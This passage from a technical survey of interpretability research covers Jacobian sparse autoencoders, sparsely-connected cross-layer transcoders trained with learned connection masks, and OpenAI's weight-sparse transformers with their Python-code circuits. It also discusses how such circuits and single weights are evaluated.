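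The objection is correct that the language model never changes. Training adjusts only the SAEs, just as W stayed the same in the two-dimensional example while the number of connections fell from four to two. But f_s includes the MLP layer, and the Jacobian of f_s is the layer's Jacobian written in terms of the latents, so a sparse Jacobian describes how this layer maps one set of latents to the other. Pruning weights would create a different model, and its remaining weights could still connect polysemantic neurons.

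A stronger objection is that SAEs have so much freedom that they could make almost any layer look sparse. As a control, Farnik and colleagues replaced a trained transformer's weights with random ones and trained standard SAEs and JSAEs on the result. The Jacobians were substantially sparser for the trained model, and switching from standard SAEs to JSAEs also made a larger relative difference to sparsity in that model. If the sparsity came entirely from the SAEs, it should have been similar in both models.

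A third commenter pointed out that this comparison depends on the scale of the activations. If training only multiplied the MLP layer's output by a small constant, every Jacobian entry would shrink and fewer would exceed the threshold. The trained model would then appear sparser although its computation had the same structure. Stretching the activations along one direction would also change the entries, even if the SAEs were retrained to fit. The commenter suggested reporting a measure that doesn't depend on scale.

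The researcher agreed with much of this. The team had considered dividing by the L2 norm but decided that it depends too heavily on the many ordinary entries, and the researcher thought norms dominated by the largest entries were more promising. The researcher also said that the comparison with random weights was not a central claim and that more data on it would be useful. The comparison of norms described earlier was between JSAEs and standard SAEs on a trained model, so it doesn't show whether scale explains the difference between trained and random weights. The control therefore suggests that training creates sparse structure, but a change of scale might explain part of the result.

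The graph also omits whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues kept that remainder as error nodes, but f_s does not include it. The MLP layer was the same in both cases, so the higher proportion of linear relations under JSAEs is a further sign that some of the simplicity comes from the choice of latents.

A penalty on interactions can also reduce them without making the latents easier to interpret. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) adds such a penalty to the training of a crosscoder, an SAE variant with one set of latents for several layers, on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The interactions decreased, but much of the computation moved onto a single latent, which preserved a significant share of the model's performance when all the others were ablated. A latent responsible for so much of the computation is unlikely to have one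 clear meaning.

### Removing many connections at once

Farnik and colleagues tested connections one pair at a time. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, tested whether a model still works when most connections are removed. They ranked the connections between two SAEs by estimated influence, kept only the strongest n, and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. They repeated this for values of n from 1 to 262,144 and used the area under the curve as the score. A low score means a few connections are enough to keep the predictions close to the original model's.

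Their model was a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. For each layer, they tried twelve strengths of the Jacobian penalty and reported the one with the best score. The table gives the scores in thousands.

| MLP layer | TopK SAEs, no penalty | JSAEs, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Second | 55.5 | 41.9 |
| Third | 156.9 | 141.6 |
| Fourth | 134.7 | 153.6 |

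The penalty improved results in the two middle layers and worsened them in the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.54%, but the scores in the table add up to a reduction of only about 1%. They suggest that they may have missed the best penalty strengths, or that the outer layers are harder to make sparse this way.

A second version of the score compares each pruned model with the unpruned model running on the SAEs' reconstructions, so it mostly ignores reconstruction error. In the third layer, the strongest penalty reduced this score from 102.7 to 9.5 but raised the original score from 156.9 to 402.7. The connections had become much sparser, but the latents no longer described the activations well enough for this to be useful. In the fourth layer, every penalty strength made even the second score worse.

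These results come from a tiny model. Farnik and colleagues worked with models up to 1,900 times its size, but did not run an equivalent comparison with transcoders. They argue that the two methods give different information: a transcoder latent shows that the layer does some computation involving a concept, while a JSAE connection shows which input features an output feature came from. They also think a meaningful numerical comparison would need better ways to score explanations of MLP circuits. Balagansky, commenting on the post, thought both methods are for the same problem and asked to see how their circuits differ.

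The efficient formula also applies only to GPT-2-style MLP layers. Most recent language models use gated layers, which multiply two projections of the input together. Farnik and colleagues expect that extending the formula to these layers will be fairly easy. Dunefsky, who had earlier published work on transcoders, asked whether JSAEs would work as well on gated models, since he had seen evidence that transcoders don't.

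Extending the penalty beyond one MLP layer is harder. Fillingham and colleagues wanted to include the normalisation step before the layer and the residual connection around it. Normalisation makes each output coordinate depend on every input coordinate, so the Jacobian required too much computation during training. They therefore fine-tuned their model to use a function that acts on each coordinate separately instead. They could not train JSAEs effectively across a whole transformer block. Because the block includes attention, its Jacobian has entries for pairs of positions as well as pairs of coordinates. They estimate that the Jacobian for a full-length input to GPT-2 small would take 2.25 terabytes of memory.

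## Cross-layer transcoders with a learned set of permitted connections

Jacobian SAEs cover one MLP layer at a time. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, applied the same idea to a whole small model by training an on/off switch for every pair of latents. The switches are the same for every input, and an earlier latent can directly affect a later one only if the switch for that pair is on. Drori posted this early-stage work on the forum LessWrong on June 18, 2025, and its title then ended in "preliminary findings".

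He wanted to remove weak connections as well as interference. A latent in an ordinary dictionary typically depends slightly on many earlier latents, and these small effects add up. If a latent gets 2 from its strongest input and 0.04 from each of fifty others, a graph with only the strongest edge accounts for half of its input.

### Two passes through the same latents

The replacement model has two dictionaries per layer. One is a cross-layer transcoder like the one Ameisen and colleagues trained. The other, which they didn't use, is an SAE on the attention layer's output. It has separate latents for the information that heads move between tokens, so connections that run through heads can have switches too.

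In the ordinary pass, each dictionary reads the original model's activations and helps to reconstruct the attention or MLP outputs. In the sparse pass, a dictionary receives only what the permitted earlier latents contribute. Leaving out constant terms, the latents of dictionary d have activities

F̃_d = σ( Σ_u (M_ud ⊙ V_ud) F̃_u ).

Here u runs over the earlier dictionaries, V_ud holds the virtual weights from u to d, and M_ud is a mask of zeros and ones with the same shape. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ is the dictionary's activation function. Suppose three earlier latents have activities 4, 2 and 5, and virtual weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.02 to a later one. Together they contribute 2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.5. If the mask removes the third connection, the total falls to 1.4.

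The sparse pass works through the layers in order, with each layer's results feeding the next. Drori lets the token vectors at the start of the residual stream reach every latent without a mask, so even a latent with few listed connections can draw on the whole token vector.

### Training the switches

Each switch has a trainable number ℓ. The program squashes ℓ to a value s between 0 and 1, and the switch is on if s exceeds 0.5. Thresholding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent would never change ℓ. Drori used a straight-through estimator, which runs the model with the exact 0 or 1 but calculates gradients as if it had used s.

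If ℓ is 0.2, for example, s is about 0.55, its slope is about 0.25, and the switch is on. If the loss rises at a rate of 0.4 as the mask value increases, the gradient for ℓ is about 0.1, and training lowers ℓ. Once ℓ drops below zero, the connection disappears from the sparse pass. The connection can come back because ℓ still receives gradients, whereas ACDC never restores a deleted edge.

A penalty on the mask pushes every switch towards off, so a switch stays on only if its connection reduces reconstruction error enough to outweigh the penalty. If two latents are never active together, their virtual weight never reduces the error, and the penalty turns the switch off. Inhibitory connections can survive because cutting one lets the latent it was suppressing fire at the wrong times, which raises the error. Measures based on how often two latents are active together miss these connections.

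Edge Pruning also learns a mask over edges, but its nodes are fixed and each mask is for a single task. Drori trained the mask and the latents together on 200 million tokens of general text, so training could change what the latents represent to reduce the number of connections they need. This produces one graph for the whole model, with the same edges for every input, which makes it more like the circuits Olah and colleagues described in 2020 than the later circuits found for single tasks.

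### Why the sparse pass needs the ordinary one

The training loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

1. the reconstruction error of the ordinary pass
2. the reconstruction error of the sparse pass
3. a faithfulness term, which penalises disagreement between the two passes
4. the penalty on the mask.

The second and fourth terms express the goal of accurate reconstruction with few connections. Training on those two alone would probably be unstable, because early layers start out inaccurate and would pass their errors to later ones. The ordinary pass gives every dictionary clean inputs from the start.

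The faithfulness term penalises disagreement between the sparse pass and the ordinary pass. Without it, the sparse pass, which is nearly a separate model, could learn to reproduce the original model's activations with different features and steps. In the ordinary pass, each dictionary reads the original activations and has only one hidden layer, which limits how far it can depart from the original computation. The penalty is meant to keep the sparse pass using the same features as the ordinary one.

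This protects the sparse pass only as far as the ordinary CLT is faithful. If the CLT takes shortcuts, as in the Boolean toy model described earlier, a sparse pass that agrees with it perfectly will take them too. In response to the remedies proposed in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a commenter changed the sparsity penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active latents were spread across layers.

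### Results on Pythia-70M

Drori trained replacements for the six-layer Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents in each dictionary and six strengths of mask penalty. He measured sparsity as the median number of connections per live latent, counting a latent as live if it fired on at least one of about a million test tokens in the sparse pass. He measured error as the share of variance left unexplained, both before and after subtracting the error of standard SAEs and CLTs trained on the same amount of text.

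Error fell as the number of connections rose, but it stayed high throughout, partly because the standard dictionaries also reconstructed the activations poorly. The gap between this error and that of the standard dictionaries levelled off above zero, even when the mask allowed every connection.

Many latents were dead, meaning they never fired. In the ordinary pass, about as many were dead as in the standard dictionaries, which suggests a basic fault in the training setup. More were dead in the sparse pass, so the mask may have made the problem worse. A dictionary with fewer than 12.5% of its latents alive has fewer usable directions than the 512 dimensions of the activations it is supposed to expand.

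Drori then examined the replacement with about 100 connections per latent. To avoid cherry-picking, he took the first three live latents from each of four dictionaries and looked at the earlier latents with the largest virtual weights to them. The table gives five examples.

| Latent responds to | Strongly connected earlier latents respond to |
|---|---|
| Capitalised words after "of" | Forms of "of" |
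| Biographies, especially education | Similar text and, further back, "university" and "faculty" |
| News about companies or countries | "business", "corporation", country names, news outlets |
| Two or three of an object, as in "three apples" | "multi-", "double-", "twin-" |
| Tokens after "y" | Tokens after "digital", "visual" or "real" |

The first three rows roughly make sense. The fourth connects related but distinct contexts, and the fifth seems to connect unrelated ones. Another latent had no discernible meaning.

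Drori called the results "vaguely reasonable" and said they had barely changed his view of the approach. He doubted that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of standard SAEs would, but had not compared the two. Without that comparison, there is no evidence that the mask makes the connections easier to interpret. He expected obvious gains only with fewer than about 20 connections per latent.

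The largest virtual weights may be a weak baseline. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a latent for the ends of words in French and other European languages, and the latent's largest weights promote Arabic script. But Drori also used size to choose which of the surviving connections to inspect, so he could have overlooked smaller ones that matter more.

### Exact zeros or small slopes

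Drori preferred a mask to a Jacobian penalty because the penalty leaves many small derivatives. A researcher then has to choose a threshold for drawing an edge, and the connections below it may still have a significant combined effect. With a mask, a forbidden connection contributes exactly zero, so the permitted edges account for everything one latent passes to another. This holds for changes of any size, whereas a derivative only describes the effect of small ones.

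Drori considered a fixed set of connections a stricter kind of sparsity than a Jacobian that varies from token to token, but did not claim it was the right kind. A model that uses different connections in different contexts might need many permitted connections, even if few matter at any one time.

However, the zeros are exact only in the replacement model. A Jacobian SAE's derivatives describe the language model's own MLP layer, apart from reconstruction error. Drori's graph instead exactly describes the sparse pass, which is a poor copy of Pythia-70M at the error levels he reported.

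### Accumulated error, memory and attention

The sparse pass loses accuracy with depth because it omits whatever each dictionary fails to reconstruct. Later layers receive slightly wrong inputs and add their own errors. Drori considered passing the reconstruction errors forward, as Marks and colleagues did, but training might then enlarge the errors to carry information to later dictionaries. Blocking gradients through the errors would be safer.

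Memory limits the method to small models. A mask between two dictionaries of 4,096 latents has about 17 million entries. A six-layer model has about 60 such pairs of dictionaries, so the masks have at least a billion entries in total for a model with 70 million parameters. The number of entries grows with the square of both the dictionary size and the number of layers.

Drori suggested training without a mask at first, then using data on which latents fire together to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate connections per latent. This would bring back the problem with inhibition.

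In a comment, he proposed computing virtual weights only between latents that are active on a given token. If each dictionary has 16 active latents, each pair of dictionaries needs 256 weights instead of 17 million. The program would have to run the ordinary pass to determine which later latents are active, so the sparse pass could no longer run on its own. As a compromise, the sparse pass could select from the 1,600 later latents that come closest to firing in the ordinary pass.

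The sparse pass takes its attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model, so its graph, like an attribution graph, doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, so such a graph would miss their main effect. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine transcoders with latents for attention. For each attention latent, these graphs list the pairs of features that contribute most to where it attends.

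### One animal or many

The latent for capitalised words after "of" had 169 connections. The four earlier dictionaries that feed it have 16,384 latents in total, so the mask had removed about 99% of the possible connections. But most of the 169 connected latents seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts. The computation apparently needed only one "of" direction, which the dictionaries had not learned.

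Drori attributes this to feature splitting, in which a dictionary learns many narrow latents instead of one broad one. If the dictionary has separate latents for elephants, lizards and cats, a later latent that depends on "animal" needs a connection to each.

He cites Lucius Bushnaq's argument that the problem may be fundamental to SAEs. A model may use "animal" in one computation and "cat" in another, so a dictionary should contain both. Suppose the model represents a cat as a + c, where a is common to all animals and c is specific to cats. If an "animal" latent writes a and a "cat" latent writes a + c, together they write 2a + c, which counts a twice. A dictionary could write a and c separately, but it would then need two active latents for a cat instead of one, so sparse activity can conflict with sparse connections.

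One commenter had hoped a penalty on the gradients between latents would counteract feature splitting, because narrow latents complicate the graph, but gave up on the idea partly because of the computation it required. Drori's mask penalty similarly discourages splitting, but it wasn't enough to prevent it in the "of" example. Drori suggested using Matryoshka SAEs, which other researchers had found to reduce feature splitting, or grouping the narrow latents by hand, as Ameisen and colleagues did.

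Fillingham and colleagues tried to reduce spurious connections between layers by sharing latents. In their Staircase SAEs, each layer's dictionary includes all the latents from earlier layers plus a new set, so a feature that persists across layers can keep the same latent. At each layer, 55–75% of the active latents came from earlier sets.

They report that sparsity across whole transformer blocks improved by 63% relative to the number of possible connections, but sharing latents also increases that number. Across the first block, a Staircase pair has twice as many possible connections as an ordinary pair, so it would show a 50% improvement even if its unadjusted score stayed the same. Across the MLP blocks, where the reported improvement was 60%, the unadjusted scores improved only in the first layer and got worse in the other three.

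### Later work on connections between latents

Researchers have continued to select connections after training. One post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) ranks a CLT latent's outgoing connections by virtual weight and by how often the two connected latents fire together. It compares two latents that respond to similar text about the colour green. The first connects to latents for hexadecimal colour codes, and the second to latents for naming colours. When a prompt asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the second latent changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the first had no effect. When the prompt asked for the hexadecimal value of green, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to the value for blue.

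In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each of ten groups to predict which one would change a given answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.446 when it saw the texts that activate each latent and the words the latent promotes, and 0.355 when it also saw the connections. The connections helped, but the test was small and the score was still closer to random than to perfect.

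In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer, without a mask. In GPT-2 small, the five largest virtual weights from a latent to the next layer made up 49.5% of the total absolute weight on average, compared with 31.5% for a CLT and 20.6% for standard SAEs. They caution that this measure overlaps with the training objective.

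Even the figure for standard SAEs is surprisingly high. For the weights from one token to 4,096 outputs, Turner and colleagues found that the median weight was about a third the size of the largest, so the five largest account for less than 1% of the total. The two studies measured different kinds of weights in different models, but the gap is large enough that the percentages need independent confirmation.

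*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested a learned ranking of virtual weights on a toy model where the weights that belong to the task are known. Pruning by this ranking gave better test losses than the alternatives, but a gradient-based method was best at identifying the known weights. Drori's mask could also do well on the loss without best identifying the right connections, because training selects its connections by their effect on the loss.

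Drori's next study of sparse connections, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, examined transformers whose own weights are sparse and so need no separate replacement model.

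## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

The weight-sparse transformers that Drori examined come from a method developed at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models while forcing nearly all of their weights to zero, which leaves the models with few connections. Jacobian SAEs and Drori's masks instead produce a sparse description of an ordinary model, and that description omits whatever it fails to reconstruct. Researchers can read a weight-sparse model's connections directly from its weights, without any reconstruction. The drawback is that they are studying a new model rather than one people already use.

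The idea comes from superposition, where a network packs many features into few neurons. If a dense network (one with nearly all its weights in use) does this, it may be approximating a much larger network in which each feature has its own neuron and few connections. Gao and colleagues tried to train the larger network directly. In their models, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates (channels) of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many channels would require many nonzero weights, so training tends to keep it in one place.

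A short post by a member of the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, points out that Jacobian SAEs are also meant to produce few connections between features. Setting most weights to zero achieves the same goal if we treat the model's own neurons and channels as its features. The post's main argument for setting weights to zero is that this leaves no interference weights. However, this method doesn't guarantee that a neuron has only one meaning.

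### Keeping only the largest weights

Most of the models have eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and a design close to GPT-2's. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code generated by two OpenAI models, part of which they had made especially simple and repetitive. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update all the weights by ordinary gradient descent.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

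Every matrix, including the ones that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, has the same fraction of nonzero entries. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the fraction falls steadily to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights and only two can be nonzero. After an update they are 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, so the last two, which are smallest in magnitude, are set to zero. Many steps later, the second has shrunk to −0.02, and a single update moves the third from 0 to 0.03, so the third replaces the second. A weight at zero can therefore return only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than a surviving weight. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method doesn't explore the possible sets of connections very efficiently. They also tried noisy masks like those of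 Cao and colleagues, which gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

The method also limits activations, though much less severely than weights. Wherever the model computes a set of activations, it keeps only the quarter with the largest absolute values. The model keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token using only the current token. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens, and the table's entries are easy to interpret.

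### Neurons and channels as nodes

A node in these models is one neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's query, key or value, or one layer's read from or write to one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

These nodes are far smaller than ACDC's. An edge in a weight-sparse model is a single weight, while an ACDC edge between two of GPT-2 small's MLP layers represents over nine million virtual weights.

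The edges also exist for every input, as in the circuits Olah and colleagues described in 2020. In a LessWrong post announcing the work, leogao (2025) emphasises that the circuits are "global rather than datapoint dependent", unlike attribution graphs. However, Gao and colleagues still needed a task to decide which edges to look at.

### Pruning to a target loss

They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. In others, it has to choose whether to read or write a file based on the file's name, or whether to close a list with one bracket or two.

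To find the circuit for a task, they freeze the model and give each node a trainable number. The node stays on if its number is above zero, and gradients reach that number through a straight-through estimator, as with Drori's switches. Training minimises

task loss + c · (number of nodes that are on),

where c sets the price of a node. The same nodes are on at every token of every prompt. After training, the program searches for the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. A model with that loss on every prompt would give the correct token a probability of about 86%.

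Gao and colleagues keep the minimal-subgraph criterion, but they also use the size of the subgraph to judge whether their training method has produced an interpretable model. Their main score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the tasks, which limits the influence of a few very large circuits. For example, circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary average of 505.

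Gao and colleagues prune for circuits that give the correct answer, whereas ACDC and Edge Pruning try to match the full model's predictions. A pruned circuit can therefore meet their target without reproducing the model's mistakes. They also rescale and shift the circuit's logits after pruning, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Drori later argued that their pruning method can find circuits that misrepresent what the model does.

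A switched-off node is fixed at its average activation over the training text, which contains all kinds of Python code. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts closely related to the task. The broader average also removes information that is the same in every task prompt but varies elsewhere, so the circuit has to include the nodes that supply that information.

For the task with sets and strings, Gao and colleagues give the example of swapping activations between pairs of prompts that use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type. The swap would leave the name unchanged, so the search would discard the nodes that copy it to where the model uses it. In early experiments, such swaps gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

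Making weights sparser doesn't settle which circuit is the right one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used the same training method on models that predict steps of proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. When they compared circuits from a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero, the groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped much more, but this overlap fell sharply when they broke ties in the scores at random. Whether the two models seem to share a circuit depends partly on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu's models had at most 90% of their weights at zero, so they were much less sparse than the sparsest OpenAI models.

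### Smaller circuits, and a test of necessity

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse and a dense model that had about the same loss on ordinary Python code. At any target loss, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller. Ranking nodes by gradients, as in attribution patching, instead of learning masks produced much larger circuits at every target loss.

The definition of an edge may account for some of the difference. Ten neurons that read from ten channels in a dense model have 100 edges, because hardly any weight is exactly zero and pruning removes only nodes. The same 20 nodes in a sparse model may have only a few edges. Drori counted nodes instead and found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of his three tasks, with a less consistent difference on the third. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges.

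Gao and colleagues also tested the opposite intervention, fixing the circuit's nodes at their averages while leaving the rest of the model running. Performance on the task dropped severely. The sparse model evidently has no complete replacement for these circuits, unlike GPT-2 small, which largely compensated for the loss of its Name Movers. But the test doesn't show that the nodes do the same job in the full model as in the pruned one, because removing them would hurt performance even if their jobs differed.

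### How the model closes a string

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They removed leftover nodes by hand and used activation patching to test their descriptions of the rest. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full.

In the tasks, a string begins with a token made of an opening parenthesis and a quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to this token. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

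An attention head in layer 10 then uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, wherever it is, and copies its type to the end of the string.

Suppose there are 20 tokens, and the product of query and key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these products, so the opening mark gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or about 95%, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for every other token, the head outputs about 0.95 or −0.95, and the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

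The query isn't exactly constant outside this task. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant on all their training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token. Removing the query raised the loss by 0.000147, so treating it as constant misses about 18% of what it contributes. On ordinary code, the head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this node because it was so easy to interpret, and that not all nodes are.

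The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that someone could have found the circuit just by following the edges, without choosing a task. That would be a big change from searching for a circuit, but it is less likely to work for the other two circuits they studied.

| Circuit | Edges from its components to the rest of the model | Could researchers trace it without a task? |
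|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Gao and colleagues are optimistic |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description | Probably difficult |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | Possibly difficult |

The circuit for tracking a variable's type uses two attention heads in turn. When the code defines a variable called "current" as an empty set, the first head copies the variable's name to the token for the set. When "current" appears again, the second head uses the name to attend to that token and copies the type from it. Gao and colleagues describe this as a partial explanation.

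### Counting brackets, and a failure the circuit predicts

The third circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A value channel in layer 2 detects opening brackets. The attention head containing this channel attends almost equally to every token, so it outputs the average of the signal over the text so far. The model uses this average to measure how deeply nested the list is. A head in layer 4 switches on only if the average is high enough, and then raises the score for two closing brackets.

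The circuit averages the brackets instead of adding them up, so the model should make two kinds of error. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and each opening bracket counts as 1. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, so the model correctly closes it with one bracket. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly uses two. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, which should cause the model to use one bracket instead of two. Adding a stray opening bracket before the flat list should cause it to use two brackets instead of one.

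Gao and colleagues found both errors in the model. An unmatched bracket in a comment made it close a flat list with two brackets, and long nested lists made it close them with only one. They tested the long lists on the unpruned model, and the errors varied with the activation of the channel that holds the average. This is stronger evidence than a good task score, because the pruning never optimised for these inputs.

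Dense models of similar ability also failed on the same long lists. They may average brackets in a similar way, but a different mechanism could also cause these failures.

The published description is simpler than the circuit that pruning found. Gao and colleagues removed a layer between the two heads that amplifies the average, and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. To check this simplification, they replaced the layer's output on that channel with a linear function of the earlier signal. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the output to zero. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

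### On, off and in between

The bracket circuit depends on how strong a signal is, as well as whether it is present, so a full explanation has to account for why a node has the value it does. In causal scrubbing, a demanding test of such explanations, researchers must be able to swap any two values they interpret the same way without changing the result. They must also be able to replace an irrelevant node's value with any other value it has on ordinary text, which is a stricter requirement than replacing it with the average.

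Gao and colleagues report that their circuits don't fully meet the requirements. To test the first requirement, they forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. This often worked, but the results were noisy. Some nodes need more than two values. For example, one node distinguishes between being outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

With the total number of parameters fixed, keeping fewer non-zero weights made circuits smaller but generally made their nodes harder to reduce to two values. The model with the smallest circuits may therefore not have the simplest nodes.

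### The cost in capability and compute

If the total number of parameters stays the same, reducing the number of non-zero weights shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting ordinary code. Adding channels and neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both the predictions and the circuits, because training could choose from more possible connections and each neuron had fewer non-zero ones.

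Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger. Making activations sparser helped at first and then hurt.

Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still lists this as a challenge. The total number of parameters, including zeros, can be much higher. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, the released model with the bracket and variable circuits, has about 400 million in total.

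A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Zero weights don't save much time on current hardware because GPUs are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and the non-zero weights are scattered. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and only about 60 trillion on other arithmetic. Training also has to calculate gradients for the weights at zero, since any of them might become non-zero again.

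Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware would handle scattered weights less efficiently than dense blocks. They don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way. They hope to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for its circuit patterns in larger dense models. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations.

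The patterns might not carry over. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models do poorly on largely the same tokens, with a correlation about as high as that between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is encouraging, but two models can do poorly on the same tokens while computing their predictions differently.

### Can researchers explain a single weight?

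OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. The 20 tasks cover only a small part of what the models learned, and a node with a clear role in one task may do something else on other code. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore worked without tasks, picking non-zero weights at random and asking when each one matters across all kinds of text. They told Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, that the goal was a short program that correctly predicts when a given weight matters.

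They set a weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text and record the passages where its predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and writes a short Python function that is meant to identify them. To test the function, they run the model again with the weight restored only at the tokens the function selects. If these are the right tokens, this should reverse most of the change in predictions, and restoring the weight everywhere else should reverse very little.

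Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only at the tokens a function selects brings the loss back to 2.3401, which undoes 90% of the increase. Restoring it only at the other tokens gives 2.3409, which undoes 10%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if restoring it at the selected tokens undoes at least 75% of the increase and restoring it at the other tokens undoes at most 25%. The function may select no more than half of all tokens, and it has to pass on text that the language model hasn't seen. A function that selects half the tokens at random would fail, because it would undo about 50% of the increase in both cases.

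They compared the OpenAI model with a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on children's stories, and with Pythia-70M. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 account of the study, reports that 17–35% of non-zero weights are interpretable in the sparse models and 5–9% in the dense ones. By July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim put the figure for the sparse models at 12–31%. When they required a weight's score to hold up across repeated samples of text, a sizeable share of weights in the sparse models passed, but almost none in the dense models did.

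The comparison is more reliable than the percentages. Changing the language model that wrote the functions altered the share of interpretable weights by up to about 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always had the higher share. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also had no access to the code that OpenAI's model was trained on, so they used another collection of Python code.

Most of the functions are very simple, such as whether the current token is a digit or whether the previous word ends in "-ed". Such functions will miss weights whose role depends on more of the text. For example, one weight in the circuit for closing strings affects predictions inside strings that are still open. Its score was −0.98 when the functions used only the current token, and 0.83 when they also used tokens up to eight positions back. The passing score is 0.75. The reported shares are therefore probably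 too low for weights of this kind.

Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because the function predicts when the weight matters but not what it contributes. Several weights together can still explain a neuron more precisely than its activity does. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, which the label "detects numbers" would hide.

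## Fitting sparse connections to existing dense models

A weight-sparse transformer is a new model, so we may learn little from its circuits about the dense models people already use. Several groups have therefore started from a dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned to translate between their activations. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained existing models further until their attention heads linked very few tokens. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrote existing weight matrices as products of sparse ones. In each case, researchers search for circuits in something other than the original model, so it is unclear how much of the result applies to the original.

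### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues place a bridge between the dense and sparse models before every attention and MLP layer. Its encoder turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, using a linear map and a step that keeps only the largest values. Its decoder is a linear map in the other direction. A bridge therefore resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose latents are the sparse model's residual channels. Unlike ordinary SAE latents, these channels already have sparse connections to the next layer, because they are part of a working sparse model.

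The training loss adds three terms to the sparse model's ordinary prediction loss. Each is a sum over all the places where there is a bridge:

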